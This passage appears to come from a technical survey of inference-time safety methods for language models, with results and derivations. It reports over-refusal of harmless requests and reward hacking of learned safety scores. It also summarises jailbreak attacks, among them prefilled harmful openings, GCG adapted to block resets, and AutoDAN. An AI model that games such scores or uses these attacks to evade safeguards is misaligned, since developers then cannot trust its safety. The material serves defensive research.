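Across five pairs of models, the average refusal rate on AdvBench's harmful requests rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. The maths model DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell only slightly, from 77.0% to 76.6%. However, the accuracy test used a faster setting with one version of the response and no judge. That setting takes about twice as long as ordinary generation, and the full method takes about five times as long.

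The specialist also picks up the safe model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set rose from 11.0% to 22.3%. Changing the mixing weight barely affected this rate, so the remedy would be a safe model that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

A simpler baseline casts some doubt on whether AlignBeam's added complexity is worthwhile. Starting each response with a fixed safe opening made the same Llama model refuse 97.7% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 23.7% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench. AlignBeam refused 94.4% and 22.3%, and used more than twice the computation.

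### Harm outside the treated tokens

A defence that adjusts only the first two tokens can't respond to anything that happens later. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses, a model protected by SafeDecoding refused and then complied. DeepSeek-Math did the same under AlignBeam when the system mixed only six tokens, so Chawla and colleagues had to extend the mixing to 20.

The usual way of counting successful attacks can hide the problem. In SafeDecoding's main tests, an attack counted as a failure if the response contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", whatever came next. By this count, DeepInception succeeded against a protected Guanaco model only 2% of the time, but GPT-4 gave the same responses an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). SecDecoding's attack success rates also come from a phrase search, and its tests include no separate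 harm score.

Harm can also come before the treated tokens. Wang and colleagues tested this with their prefilled answers, in which the first 20 tokens are already harmful when the defence starts to act. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 34.2% | 34.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama2-13B | 32.4% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
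| Vicuna-7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 10.3% |

SafeDecoding gave almost no protection here. Its expert had learned to refuse only at the start of a response, and refusal tokens may not have been among those that both models ranked highly. TinyLlama, by contrast, had been trained for this situation, and the system used it throughout the response.

Other evidence suggests that a safe opening is often enough. Two people read 200 D-STT responses that the phrase search had counted as harmless, 50 from each of four models, and found no harmful continuations. Gu and colleagues also ran an attack designed to make the model continue from the forced "I" with "am happy to help". In one example, Llama2 did so, but then said it could not provide the information and recommended concerts in Scotland. None of the 20 attack prompts succeeded on any of the four models. However, the researchers had optimised the prompts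 only for Llama2, so the results for the other three models are weaker evidence.

Differences between the models probably explain much of the disagreement. All four models tested with D-STT had safety training, so once a response began like a refusal, they tended to finish it as one. DeepSeek-Math was never trained to refuse, and Xu and colleagues' example of a reversed refusal comes from Guanaco, which most jailbreaks succeeded against when it had no defence. A short intervention therefore works best on models that safety training has already made less vulnerable.

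On WildJailbreak, a set of longer and more elaborate attacks, AlignBeam raised the average refusal rate only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to harmful content that appears after the mixed tokens, in which case mixing the models' probabilities for more tokens should help. But the safe model may also have failed to recognise the disguised requests, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku at first failed to recognise the request for a bomb. Both models would then give high probability to the same harmful tokens, and mixing would change very little, even over more tokens.

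## Choosing tokens by how safe the whole response is likely to be

A second model can show which tokens a safer writer would choose. A more direct approach is to estimate how likely the whole response is to be safe if the original model writes a given token and then continues as usual. This estimate is the token's predicted safety, V, which most papers call the value function. If 90 of every 100 continuations after a token are safe, V for that token is 0.9.

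Predicting how safe the whole response will be can distinguish between tokens that are harmless in themselves. Neither "Sure" nor "However" violates a content policy, but after a request for a weapon they lead to very different responses. The remaining problem is how far V should override the original model's token probabilities.

### The trade-off as an equation

At each step, let p be the original model's probability for each token, and let q be the probability the system uses instead. One way to balance safety against closeness to the original model is to choose the q that maximises

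(average V under q) − (1/λ) × KL(q, p)

The first term is the predicted safety of the next token, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. When λ is close to zero, the penalty dominates and q stays close to p. When λ is large, safety dominates. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proved that this problem has exactly one solution:

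q* = p × exp(λV) / Z

Z is the sum of p × exp(λV) over all tokens, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why q* is best, put the definition of KL divergence into the objective and collect terms. The objective becomes

(1/λ) × (log Z − KL(q, q*))

The term log Z does not depend on q, and KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at q = q*.

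This solution keeps every token but multiplies the odds of one token over another by exp(λ × the difference in their V values). DExperts uses a formula of the same shape, with the log ratio of its expert and anti-expert probabilities in place of V.

A hard filter instead never allows the system to choose a token with V below a threshold c. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, showed that dropping those tokens and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one gives the distribution closest to p that satisfies this rule.

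In this invented example, the most likely of three tokens probably leads to a harmful response:

| | V | Original model | Soft tilt, λ = 2 | Hard filter, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Token B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Token C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Average V | | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.24 | 1.20 |

For the tilt, the three products p × exp(λV) are 1.04, 1.51 and 0.33, and dividing each by their sum, 2.89, gives the probabilities shown. The filter is safer here but moves much further from the original model. These differences come mostly from the chosen settings. With λ at about 8.7, the tilt would reach the same average V as the filter, at almost the same KL divergence.

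The two methods differ more on harmless prompts. Suppose the three tokens have the same probabilities but V is 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90. All three pass the filter, so their probabilities stay the same. The tilt with λ = 2 still shifts them to 0.713, 0.245 and 0.043, and with λ = 10 they become 0.757, 0.221 and 0.022. Over several hundred tokens, such small shifts can produce a different answer from the original model's, even though both are safe.

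### Where the estimate comes from

In principle, a system could skip V and tilt the probabilities of complete responses, using a score for each one. But Z would then be a sum over every possible response, which no computer could calculate. Working token by token makes the sum manageable, but the system must then score unfinished text.

Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train a scorer for this. The first, from an earlier method called FUDGE, has the original model write many complete responses, scores each one, and trains the scorer to predict that score from every partial version of the response. The second, CD-Q, relies on V at any point being equal to the average V after the next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities. It trains the scorer to match this average at each token and uses the actual score only at the end. CD-Q can therefore learn from existing responses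 that the original model didn't write.

### Controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS

Mudgal and colleagues' method, controlled decoding, either applies the soft tilt at every token or works on blocks. In the block version, the original model writes K alternatives for the next M tokens, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N sampling does the same with complete responses, so a user has to wait until all of them are finished. The block version lets the user read the response while the model is still writing it, and it reached the same scores as best-of-N with as little as a tenth of the alternatives.

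ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, introduced, needs no special scorer. It takes the k most likely tokens, has an ordinary reward model rate the text with each one added, and picks the token with the highest value of

model's output for the token + w × reward

A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. On LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised the average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding, as measured by the same reward model that guided it. As w, the weight on the reward, increased, the average reward rose up to a point and then fell. When w was too large, the text also drifted from the subject of the prompt. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high w favours tokens with a good immediate score over a coherent response.

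The reward model behind ARGS was trained on complete responses, so its ratings of fragments may be unreliable. It also has to rate every candidate token. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, which reduces both problems by scoring whole segments. A segment ends where the model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new unit of meaning begins. The system accepts a segment if the text so far scores above a threshold, which rises as the response gets longer. If the score is below the threshold, the system may still accept the segment, but this becomes less likely the further the score falls short. After a rejection, the model generates a new version of the segment.

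For a 128-token response from a 7B Llama model, ARGS with 40 candidates called the reward model 5,120 times, while CARDS called it about 39 times. Generating 100 responses took 239 minutes with ARGS and 76 with CARDS. On Mistral-7B, CARDS raised the average reward from 5.05 to 12.49 but lowered attack success on AdvBench only from 71% to 63%. A reward model of this kind measures general preference, so a response can score much higher without being much safer.

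### Value-filtered decoding

All three methods can alter responses that would have been safe anyway. Value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues proposed in May 2026, applies the hard filter to limit how often this happens. It estimates V with a probe on the original model's activations.

To train the probe, the researchers had the model answer each of 5,000 prompts 16 or 24 times. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labeled every response safe or unsafe, and the probe learned to predict that label from the activations at each token.

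Generation works as follows:

1. The original model draws a token in the usual way.
2. The probe estimates V with that token added. If V is at least c, the system keeps the token and moves on.
3. Otherwise, the model draws 39 more candidates, and the system keeps the first one that passes.
4. If none of them passes, the system uses the candidate with the highest estimate.

Repeated drawing gives exactly the hard filter's distribution, unless the system resorts to the last step. In the three-token example, the model would draw token A 70% of the time and the system would reject it, leaving B and C in their original proportions of five to one. If the first token drawn passes, the method adds little work, because the model has to process that token anyway before writing the next.

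The method can only choose from the tokens that the model draws. Suppose that in the middle of a harmful sentence, the safe continuations have a combined probability of 1%. There is then a 67% chance that none of 40 candidates is safe, in which case the method has to pick the least harmful one. Coherence pressure limits this method too, although checking V from the first token should often steer the response away before it reaches such a sentence.

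If V were exact, the filter could never make the model less safe on average. V at any point is the average of V over the possible next tokens, so removing the tokens below a threshold can't lower that average. For the same reason, once V has reached c, at least one next token must have a V of c or more. After the first token, there would then always be an acceptable next token, though the filter might still fail to draw one.

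### Bounding false interventions

A false intervention happens when the filter rejects a token in a response that would have turned out safe. Let s be the share of the original model's responses to a prompt that are safe. Einbinder and colleagues proved that, with exact V, the share of safe responses that suffer a false intervention is at most

c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − s) / s

If every prompt has a 95% chance of a safe response, the second factor is 0.053, so the bound is 1.3% for c = 0.2 and 5.3% for c = 0.5.

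An example shows why. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses are safe, 50 are unsafe, and c is 0.2. By the definition of V, a response has at least an 80% chance of ending up unsafe when its V first drops below 0.2. Only 50 responses are unsafe, so on average V can drop below 0.2 in at most 62.5 responses. At most 12.5 of those are safe, which is 1.3% of the 950 safe responses.

The proof uses the ratio of the text's probability so far among unsafe responses to its probability among safe ones. This ratio starts at 1. Among safe responses, its expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. With s = 0.95, V can drop below 0.2 only if the ratio exceeds 76, so the chance of this happening to a safe response is at most 1 in 76, or about 1.3%.

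The formula's average over safe responses equals the overall ratio of unsafe to safe responses. A model whose responses are 84% safe has a bound of 4.8% for c = 0.2 and 19% for c = 0.5. If half of the responses are unsafe, the bound for c = 0.5 is 100%, which is no guarantee. The guarantee is therefore most useful for a model that is already fairly safe with its usual users.

### Calibrating the threshold

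The proof fails if V comes from a probe, because a score of 0.2 may not mean that 80% of such responses end up unsafe. The probes ranked responses well, but their scores differed from the observed share of safe responses by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. If a probe's scores are too low, the filter will interrupt more safe responses than the formula allows.

Calibration replaces the formula with a direct measurement. The developer chooses a maximum rate of false interventions, α, and collects safe responses that the original model wrote without the filter. For each response, the developer records the lowest score the probe gave at any token. The filter would have interrupted exactly those responses whose lowest score is below c, so the developer picks the highest c that keeps the number of interruptions within a limit set by α. With 860 safe responses and an α of 5%, the limit is 42,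 slightly below 5% of 860 to allow for chance variation in the sample.

This guarantee holds for any probe, however inaccurate. A bad probe forces a lower c, which makes the filter less effective at preventing harm, but it doesn't increase false interventions beyond α. The guarantee requires future prompts to come from the same population as the calibration prompts, so it may not cover a new group of users whose harmless questions the probe scores as riskier.

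### Results with the filter

Einbinder and colleagues ran their experiments on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, three datasets that include many harmful requests. The Llama model that had labelled the training data was also used to judge the results. They compared trade-off curves for the filter, controlled decoding, ARGS and CARDS. They also found that the measured rate of false interventions closely followed α.

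At a given level of safety, the filter's responses were the most similar to the original model's. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as those of the other methods and sometimes better, though not on PKU-SafeRLHF. The clearest benefit was that the filter mostly preserved the quality of responses that were already safe, while the other methods lowered it.

All four methods used the same probe, so the tests isolate the effect of the selection rule. But some competing methods differed from their published forms. CARDS is designed to score whole segments, but here it had to accept or reject single tokens. The researchers also describe ARGS as adding the score to a token's probability, whereas *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which also tests ARGS, adds it to the logit. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, while logits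 often differ by much more. Adding the score to probabilities therefore lets it override the model's ranking of tokens more easily, which may have made ARGS look worse.

The results for HH-RLHF show what different values of α mean in practice. Without the filter, 84% of the responses were harmless.

| Limit on false interventions (α) | Responses unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Tokens per second |
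|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 69 |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 65 |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 62 |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 57 |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45 |

The strictest limit protected most safe responses but produced no measurable gain in safety. Raising safety to 93.5% required a setting that allowed the filter to interrupt up to 45% of safe responses. The replacement for an interrupted response may be just as good, but 45% is far above the 1% to 5% that the formula suggests for a model that is usually safe. A more accurate probe would probably help most, because it would allow a higher c at the same α.

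The decline in helpfulness is hard to interpret. The judge counted a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when the user asked for help with a crime, so making a model safer almost has to lower this score. The differences between neighbouring rows are also within the margin of error.

The published examples show that the filter can change the direction of a response smoothly. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, Mistral began by saying it could "certainly provide some". The original version went on to give advice for people fascinated by heists, while the filtered version finished the same sentence with tips on appraising jewellery. But the filter can also make a response less safe. The original model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, while the filtered version changed course partway through the refusal and began to describe one. Once the system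 replaces a token, the rest of the response is a new random draw, and a token that passes the threshold can still lead to harm.

### What happens when the score is wrong

An error in V affects a filter only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the three-token example, no V is within 0.1 of c = 0.5, so errors of up to 0.1 would have no effect. The tilt changes with every error, but Einbinder and colleagues proved that errors of up to η can move at most tanh(λη/2) of the total probability between tokens. For errors of up to 0.1, that is at most 10% when λ is 2 and 46% when λ is 10. The filter does worse when many likely tokens are close to the threshold, since a small error can then admit or remove them completely.

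The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the probe's scores at each token. At the highest level, the noise varied twice as much as the scores normally do within a response. The table gives the share of harmless responses.

| Dataset | Original model | Controlled decoding, no noise → most noise | Filter, no noise → most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% → 89.0% | 93.5% → 94.5% |
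| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% → 79.5% | 93.5% → 87.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% → 87.0% | 92.5% → 89.5% |

The filter was safer than controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. But the comparison used a weak tilt (λ = 0.2), which changes the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. The researchers set the filter's α to 45%, 85% and 65% on the three datasets to give both methods a similar target for predicted safety, but these settings allowed the filter to change most safe responses on two of the datasets. The results show that the filter tolerates noise well, but they are weaker evidence that it is safer than controlled decoding in general. On PKU-SafeRLHF, noise hurt the filter more than it hurt controlled decoding.

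### Deriving the strength from a safety limit

In most of these tests, the researchers compared several values of λ. A developer can also set a required level of safety and calculate the smallest λ that achieves it. If the average V in the three-token example has to be at least 0.80, the smallest λ is about 3.6. On the harmless prompt, the average V is already above 0.80, so λ can be zero and the tilt changes nothing. The tilt therefore disturbs harmless text mainly because systems use the same λ everywhere. Einbinder and colleagues derive the version that calculates a separate λ at each token, but their experiments with controlled decoding use a fixed λ.

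Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the same reasoning to complete responses, with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. They look for the most helpful distribution of responses, with a penalty for KL divergence, whose average harm score stays below a limit. The solution is again a soft tilt, using the combined score

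helpfulness − μ × harm

where μ acts as a price for harm. (The paper calls it λ, but it has a different role from λ above, which sets the weight of safety against KL divergence.) Raising the price never increases average harm, so a simple search can find the lowest price that meets the limit.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely responses, one scoring 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harm, and the other scoring 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harm. With a weight of 1 on the KL penalty, the average harm is 0.46 at a harm weight of zero, 0 at a harm weight of 0.5, and −0.5 at a harm weight of 1.05. No finite harm weight lowers the average to −1, because the system would have to stop using the first response altogether.

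To find the price for real models, the researchers generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They then used it in best-of-N sampling with 20 candidates per prompt. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, where lower harm scores are better:

| Limit on average harm | Price (μ) | Average harm reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
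| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Not achievable |

The method met every achievable limit. The jump in the weight on safety at a limit of −4.50 is a useful warning, because helpfulness hardly affects the choice at that weight. Selecting among a model's responses can't make the output safer than the safest responses the model is likely to write. The limit applies only to the average, so many slightly safer responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

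With the limit at −4, best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the inference-time methods. When the researchers used the same combined score to choose individual tokens, it no longer guaranteed that the limit would be met, and the text was less helpful than the unsteered model's. CD-Q did best among these token-level methods and ARGS did badly. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the gap to CD-Q's scorer having been trained to judge partial responses.

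These rankings came from a pair of models trained to score helpfulness and harm. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same responses, changing the penalty on harm made almost no difference to best-of-N. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate the two qualities well. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the original pair. That is plausible, but a link between the harm model and the original graders may also explain the difference. The harm model that guided the selection was trained on BeaverTails, and the original graders come from the group that released that dataset, so some of the improvement may be specific to how these related models score harm.

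### Gaming the score

Any learned score measures safety imperfectly, and selecting strongly for high scores also favors responses that the score overrates. If four responses are equally safe and the score has random errors, the highest score will overstate safety by about one standard deviation of the error, on average. With 100 responses, the overestimate is about 2.5 standard deviations. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

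Random errors alone only make the score too optimistic. True quality declines when systematic errors give some strange responses high scores they don't deserve. Having more candidates makes such a response more likely to appear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using one reward model as the truth and another as its imperfect substitute. The gap between the two scores widened as the KL divergence from the original model grew. During reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the true score at a given KL divergence. The KL term in the objective therefore limits how far a system moves from the original model, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

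Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied the effect without any training. They proved that, under some mathematical conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once as best-of-N uses more candidates. In the typical bad case, it rises and then falls. Because there is only one reversal, a developer with some trustworthy ratings can search for the number of candidates that gives the highest quality. Another remedy is to draw the final response at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely, instead of always taking the top one.

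Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, give an example from school mathematics, where answers are easy to check. When a reward model chose among Llama-3.2-3B's answers, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. The researchers then trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, so they subtracted the error from the reward. Accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. On two harder problem sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining the two, so this reward model was often a poor guide. A penalty for unusual text might work less well for safety, because if a model usually complies with a jailbreak, its refusals would look unusual.

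Value-filtered decoding optimizes the score less strongly than most of these methods, because it accepts the first token above the threshold, no matter how far above it is. But if it rejects 40 candidates, it takes the highest-scoring one, and an overestimated score is then especially likely to decide the choice. On HH-RLHF, 5% or fewer of the responses needed this last step when α was 45% or lower, but 68% needed it when α was 85%.

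## Rewinding or redirecting a response in progress

Value-filtered decoding has few safe options when nearly every likely token leads to harm. Another group of methods changes the text the model is continuing. The model writes normally until a detector flags the text. The system then adds to the text or deletes the end of it to make a safe continuation likely. The pressure to stay coherent with the existing text then favours the correction.

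### A hidden sentence

Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, introduced SafeNudge, which adds text. From the sixth token on, a small classifier reads the final-layer activations at the latest token and estimates the probability that the response is unsafe. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra work. If the estimate exceeds a threshold τ, the system does the following:

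1. It drops the token the model was about to add.
2. It inserts a sentence, hidden from the user, in which the model apologises for nearly writing something unsafe and promises a very safe response.
3. It copies the last k tokens of the visible response after the hidden sentence.
4. The model continues from the copied words, and the user sees them only once.

The copying keeps the visible text readable. Without it, the model would start a new sentence after the hidden one, and the user would see one sentence break off and another begin. In a published example, the prompt asks for a website that spreads conspiracy theories. The original model offers one "for the purpose of this exercise" and invents misleading articles for it. With SafeNudge, the same sentence ends "for the purpose of education and exposure", and the site presents counterarguments and evidence.

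Only the classifier needs training. Fonseca and colleagues trained it on answers to harmful requests, to ordinary tasks, and to harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, such as a plan to donate to a charity instead of stealing from one. The rewrites should stop the classifier from relying on the topic alone. On new examples, it caught 97% of the unsafe responses, and 88% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

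The SafeNudge paper tests its method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 260 harmful requests, simulating a successful jailbreak by making every answer start with a phrase like "Sure, here is a". It also uses 260 harmless tasks from IFEval. It compares SafeNudge with its own version of FUDGE, which gives zero probability to any candidate token that the classifier labels unsafe.

| | Original model | FUDGE-style filter | SafeNudge |
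|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 55.4% | 45.4% | 25.0% |
| Perplexity, harmful requests | 5.41 | 20.2 | 6.59 |
| Time per token, harmful requests | 0.223 | 0.685 | 0.295 |
| Perplexity, harmless tasks | 10.5 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| IFEval score | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The filter's perplexity on harmful requests is what we would expect from coherence pressure, because the filter kept rejecting likely continuations of a harmful answer and left the model with unlikely ones. SafeNudge changed the context once and then didn't restrict the model's word choices. It also needed only one classifier reading per token, whereas the filter had to test every candidate.

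Fonseca and colleagues reduced successful jailbreaks from 55.4% to 25.0%. The 30% reduction they report is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 55%. They call the effects on speed and fluency minimal and negligible, which understates a 32% increase in time per token and a 22% increase in perplexity.

The results on harmless tasks are more worrying. Perplexity rose by 38%, more than with the filter, and the IFEval score dropped by 6 points. SafeNudge only alters a response when the classifier flags it as harmful, so the likely cause is that it intervenes on harmless responses by mistake. Raising τ would make these mistakes rarer but also let more harmful answers through.

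On an "uncensored" version of the same model, SafeNudge lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 82.7% to 72.3%. The hidden sentence is only a request for safety, so its effect probably depends on the model's own safety training.

The detector may also do worse on harm that starts late in the response. In these tests, it usually flagged a jailbroken answer within the first 5 to 20 tokens. But in *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that activations at the latest ordinary token separated harmful from harmless responses less accurately as they got longer. SafeNudge also corrects each response only once, because repeated corrections slowed generation.

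### Erasing the last forty tokens

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that deletes text as well as adding it. The system holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer that the user can't see yet. After every 20 new tokens, a separate guard model checks the request and the whole response so far. If the guard model flags a problem, the system clears the buffer, restores the language model's internal state from 40 tokens earlier, and generates the text again, up to five times.

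The retry can use any method. The researchers propose introspection, in which the model reads the request and its faulty answer, then writes a short self-criticism beginning "oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This goes into the buffer, and the model continues from there. Unlike SafeNudge's hidden sentence, the criticism stays in the visible response.

The system needs no new training, but it does need a guard model. As the guard, Hu and colleagues used an existing 13-billion-parameter classifier to monitor Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model about half that size. They measured quality as the win rate against GPT-4o's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. They measured delay as the average number of tokens a user has to wait for, counting 40 at the start and 40 more for each rollback. Without intervention, 12.3% of responses were harmful.

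| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Delay (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding at every token | 6.55% | 0.01% | |
| Rollback and plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.34% | 66.15 |
| Rollback and ARGS | 6.59% | 56.20% | 61.06 |
| Rollback and contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63% | 57.71 |
| Rollback and introspection | 4.53% | 55.95% | 57.06 |

Plain resampling helped very little. Deleting 40 tokens leaves the earlier text in place, and the model tends to continue from it in the same way. Adding new text to the context helped more. Inserting only the opening words of the apology lowered harmful responses to 6.09%, and having the model write the full criticism lowered them to 4.53%. Opening with "wait" instead of the apology worked about as well (4.44%).

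The first row makes rollback look better than it should. Contrastive decoding here subtracts the logits of an uncensored model, multiplied by a strength α, from those of the original. At the table's α = 1, this removes what the two models have in common, including most of their grammar. The DExperts formula doesn't have this problem, so the near-zero quality score is weak evidence about methods that act at every token in general. Contrastive decoding also filled the buffer in the fourth row, so some of those replacements may have passed the guard because they were unreadable.

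A more general problem with the safety figures is that the same classifier decided when to roll back and which final responses counted as harmful. A system that retries until a classifier labels its output safe will score well on that classifier, even when the output is harmful text that the classifier misses. The comparison between kinds of retry is more informative, because they all had this advantage.

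The average delay of 57.06 tokens is 17.06 more than the initial 40, which implies about 43 rollbacks per 100 responses. Only about 12 in 100 responses would have been harmful, so the system must have rolled some back more than once or interrupted some that would have been safe.

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of trading speed for safety. With a 20-token buffer, allowing more retries reduced the share of harmful responses to about 4.5% but no further. Enlarging the buffer reduced it to about 1%, with an average delay of 120 tokens. A longer rollback removes more of the text leading the model towards harm, whereas another short retry starts from the same place. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

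A version that uses less compute checks the response only until the guard first flags a problem. It then rolls back once and uses contrastive decoding for the rest of the response. This kept the average delay at 40 tokens and lowered harmful responses to 3.54%, but quality fell to 45.41%.

### Rolling back one claim at a time

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) rolls back to the end of the previous claim, whereas a fixed buffer can cut a sentence anywhere. A claim ends where the model gives a high enough probability to a full stop or line break, provided the claim has reached a minimum length. The guard checks each completed claim, and the system rewrites only those that fail. The rewritten text therefore starts at a natural boundary, where a change of direction is less noticeable.

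Kang and colleagues state a theorem that the output has exactly the original model's distribution, restricted to responses the guard accepts. The theorem assumes that a response with an unacceptable beginning is unacceptable as a whole. Even then, it doesn't hold in general for a method that rewrites only the latest claim.

Suppose a response consists of two claims. The model opens with A or B equally often, and the guard accepts both. After A, 90% of second claims are acceptable, and after B only 10% are. If the guard filtered complete responses, 90% of those it accepted would begin with A. But the algorithm keeps its first opening and retries only the second claim, so half of its responses begin with B. The text should still be fluent because the original model writes every claim, but the method can retry many times after an opening that nearly always leads to harm. If it gets stuck, it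 alters the model's stored activations with random noise or similar changes to get more varied text, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

Claim rewriting took about 7 seconds per prompt, or less than 5 when the guard stored its earlier computations, while generating ten complete responses and picking the safest took more than 40 seconds. Claim rewriting also had the lowest risk scores of the methods compared, which included SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder. The main experiments measured risk and speed but not text quality.

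The original model can also check its own output. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes progressive self-reflection, a method that prompts the model after every 32 tokens to judge whether the text is harmful. If the answer is yes, the system discards those 32 tokens and samples again. This needs no second model but adds a short generation at every check.

### Models trained to take text back

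In the methods described so far, an outside program decides when to rewind. A developer can instead train the model to decide, though this changes the model's weights. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to produce a reset token when a response had become unsafe, and then start the answer again. The model can read the unsafe draft while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake. The system discards everything up to the reset token before returning the response.

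Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw a harmful request and the beginning of an unsafe answer, and learned to continue with a reset and a safe answer. The training target excluded the unsafe beginning so that the model wouldn't learn to write it. In the second, the model learned from pairs of responses to prefer a reset after an unsafe beginning and to avoid one after a safe beginning. Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts after the first stage alone, and on 49.9% after the second.

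Adding resets to the same two stages of training reduced unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% on Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests general helpfulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama but fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma. The safety benefit was larger under random sampling. At a temperature of 1, 14.4% of the ordinary Llama model's answers were unsafe, compared with 2.8% for the model that could reset.

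Many of the resets were probably unnecessary, because Llama reset on half of the prompts, while the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. In one example, the model refused to write a tutorial on fake news, reset, and refused again. On safety prompts, resets delayed the first useful word by an average of one second and reduced useful tokens per second by about 12%. On ordinary requests, the model rarely reset and throughput hardly changed.

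After training, a developer can adjust how often the model resets by subtracting a fixed number from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay and kept safety at a similar level. Subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers.

The researchers also attacked the Llama models with AutoDAN, which produces long role-playing prompts, and an adapted version of GCG, which searches for text that prevents both resets and refusals.

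| Attack | Success without resets | Success with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful beginning supplied | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| GCG adapted to prevent resets | 73.0% | 21.0% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% |

The first row is the situation in which SafeDecoding gave almost no protection. The AutoDAN result shows a different weakness. A reset doesn't remove the jailbreak from the prompt, so the second answer can also be harmful. Llama reset in 84.5% of AutoDAN attempts, so at most 15.5% could have succeeded without a reset. The other successes, at least 21.5% of all attempts, must have come after one.

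A complete restart is wasteful when the problem is small, such as one offensive comment in several pages of working code. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to name the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. The program that displays the response removes those tokens, and the model continues from that point. To create training examples, the researchers inserted harmful passages into the model's own good answers, so the original text supplied a correct continuation in the same style. A model trained with an earlier method, which used answers written by a different model, won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. A model trained on the new examples won 49.4%.

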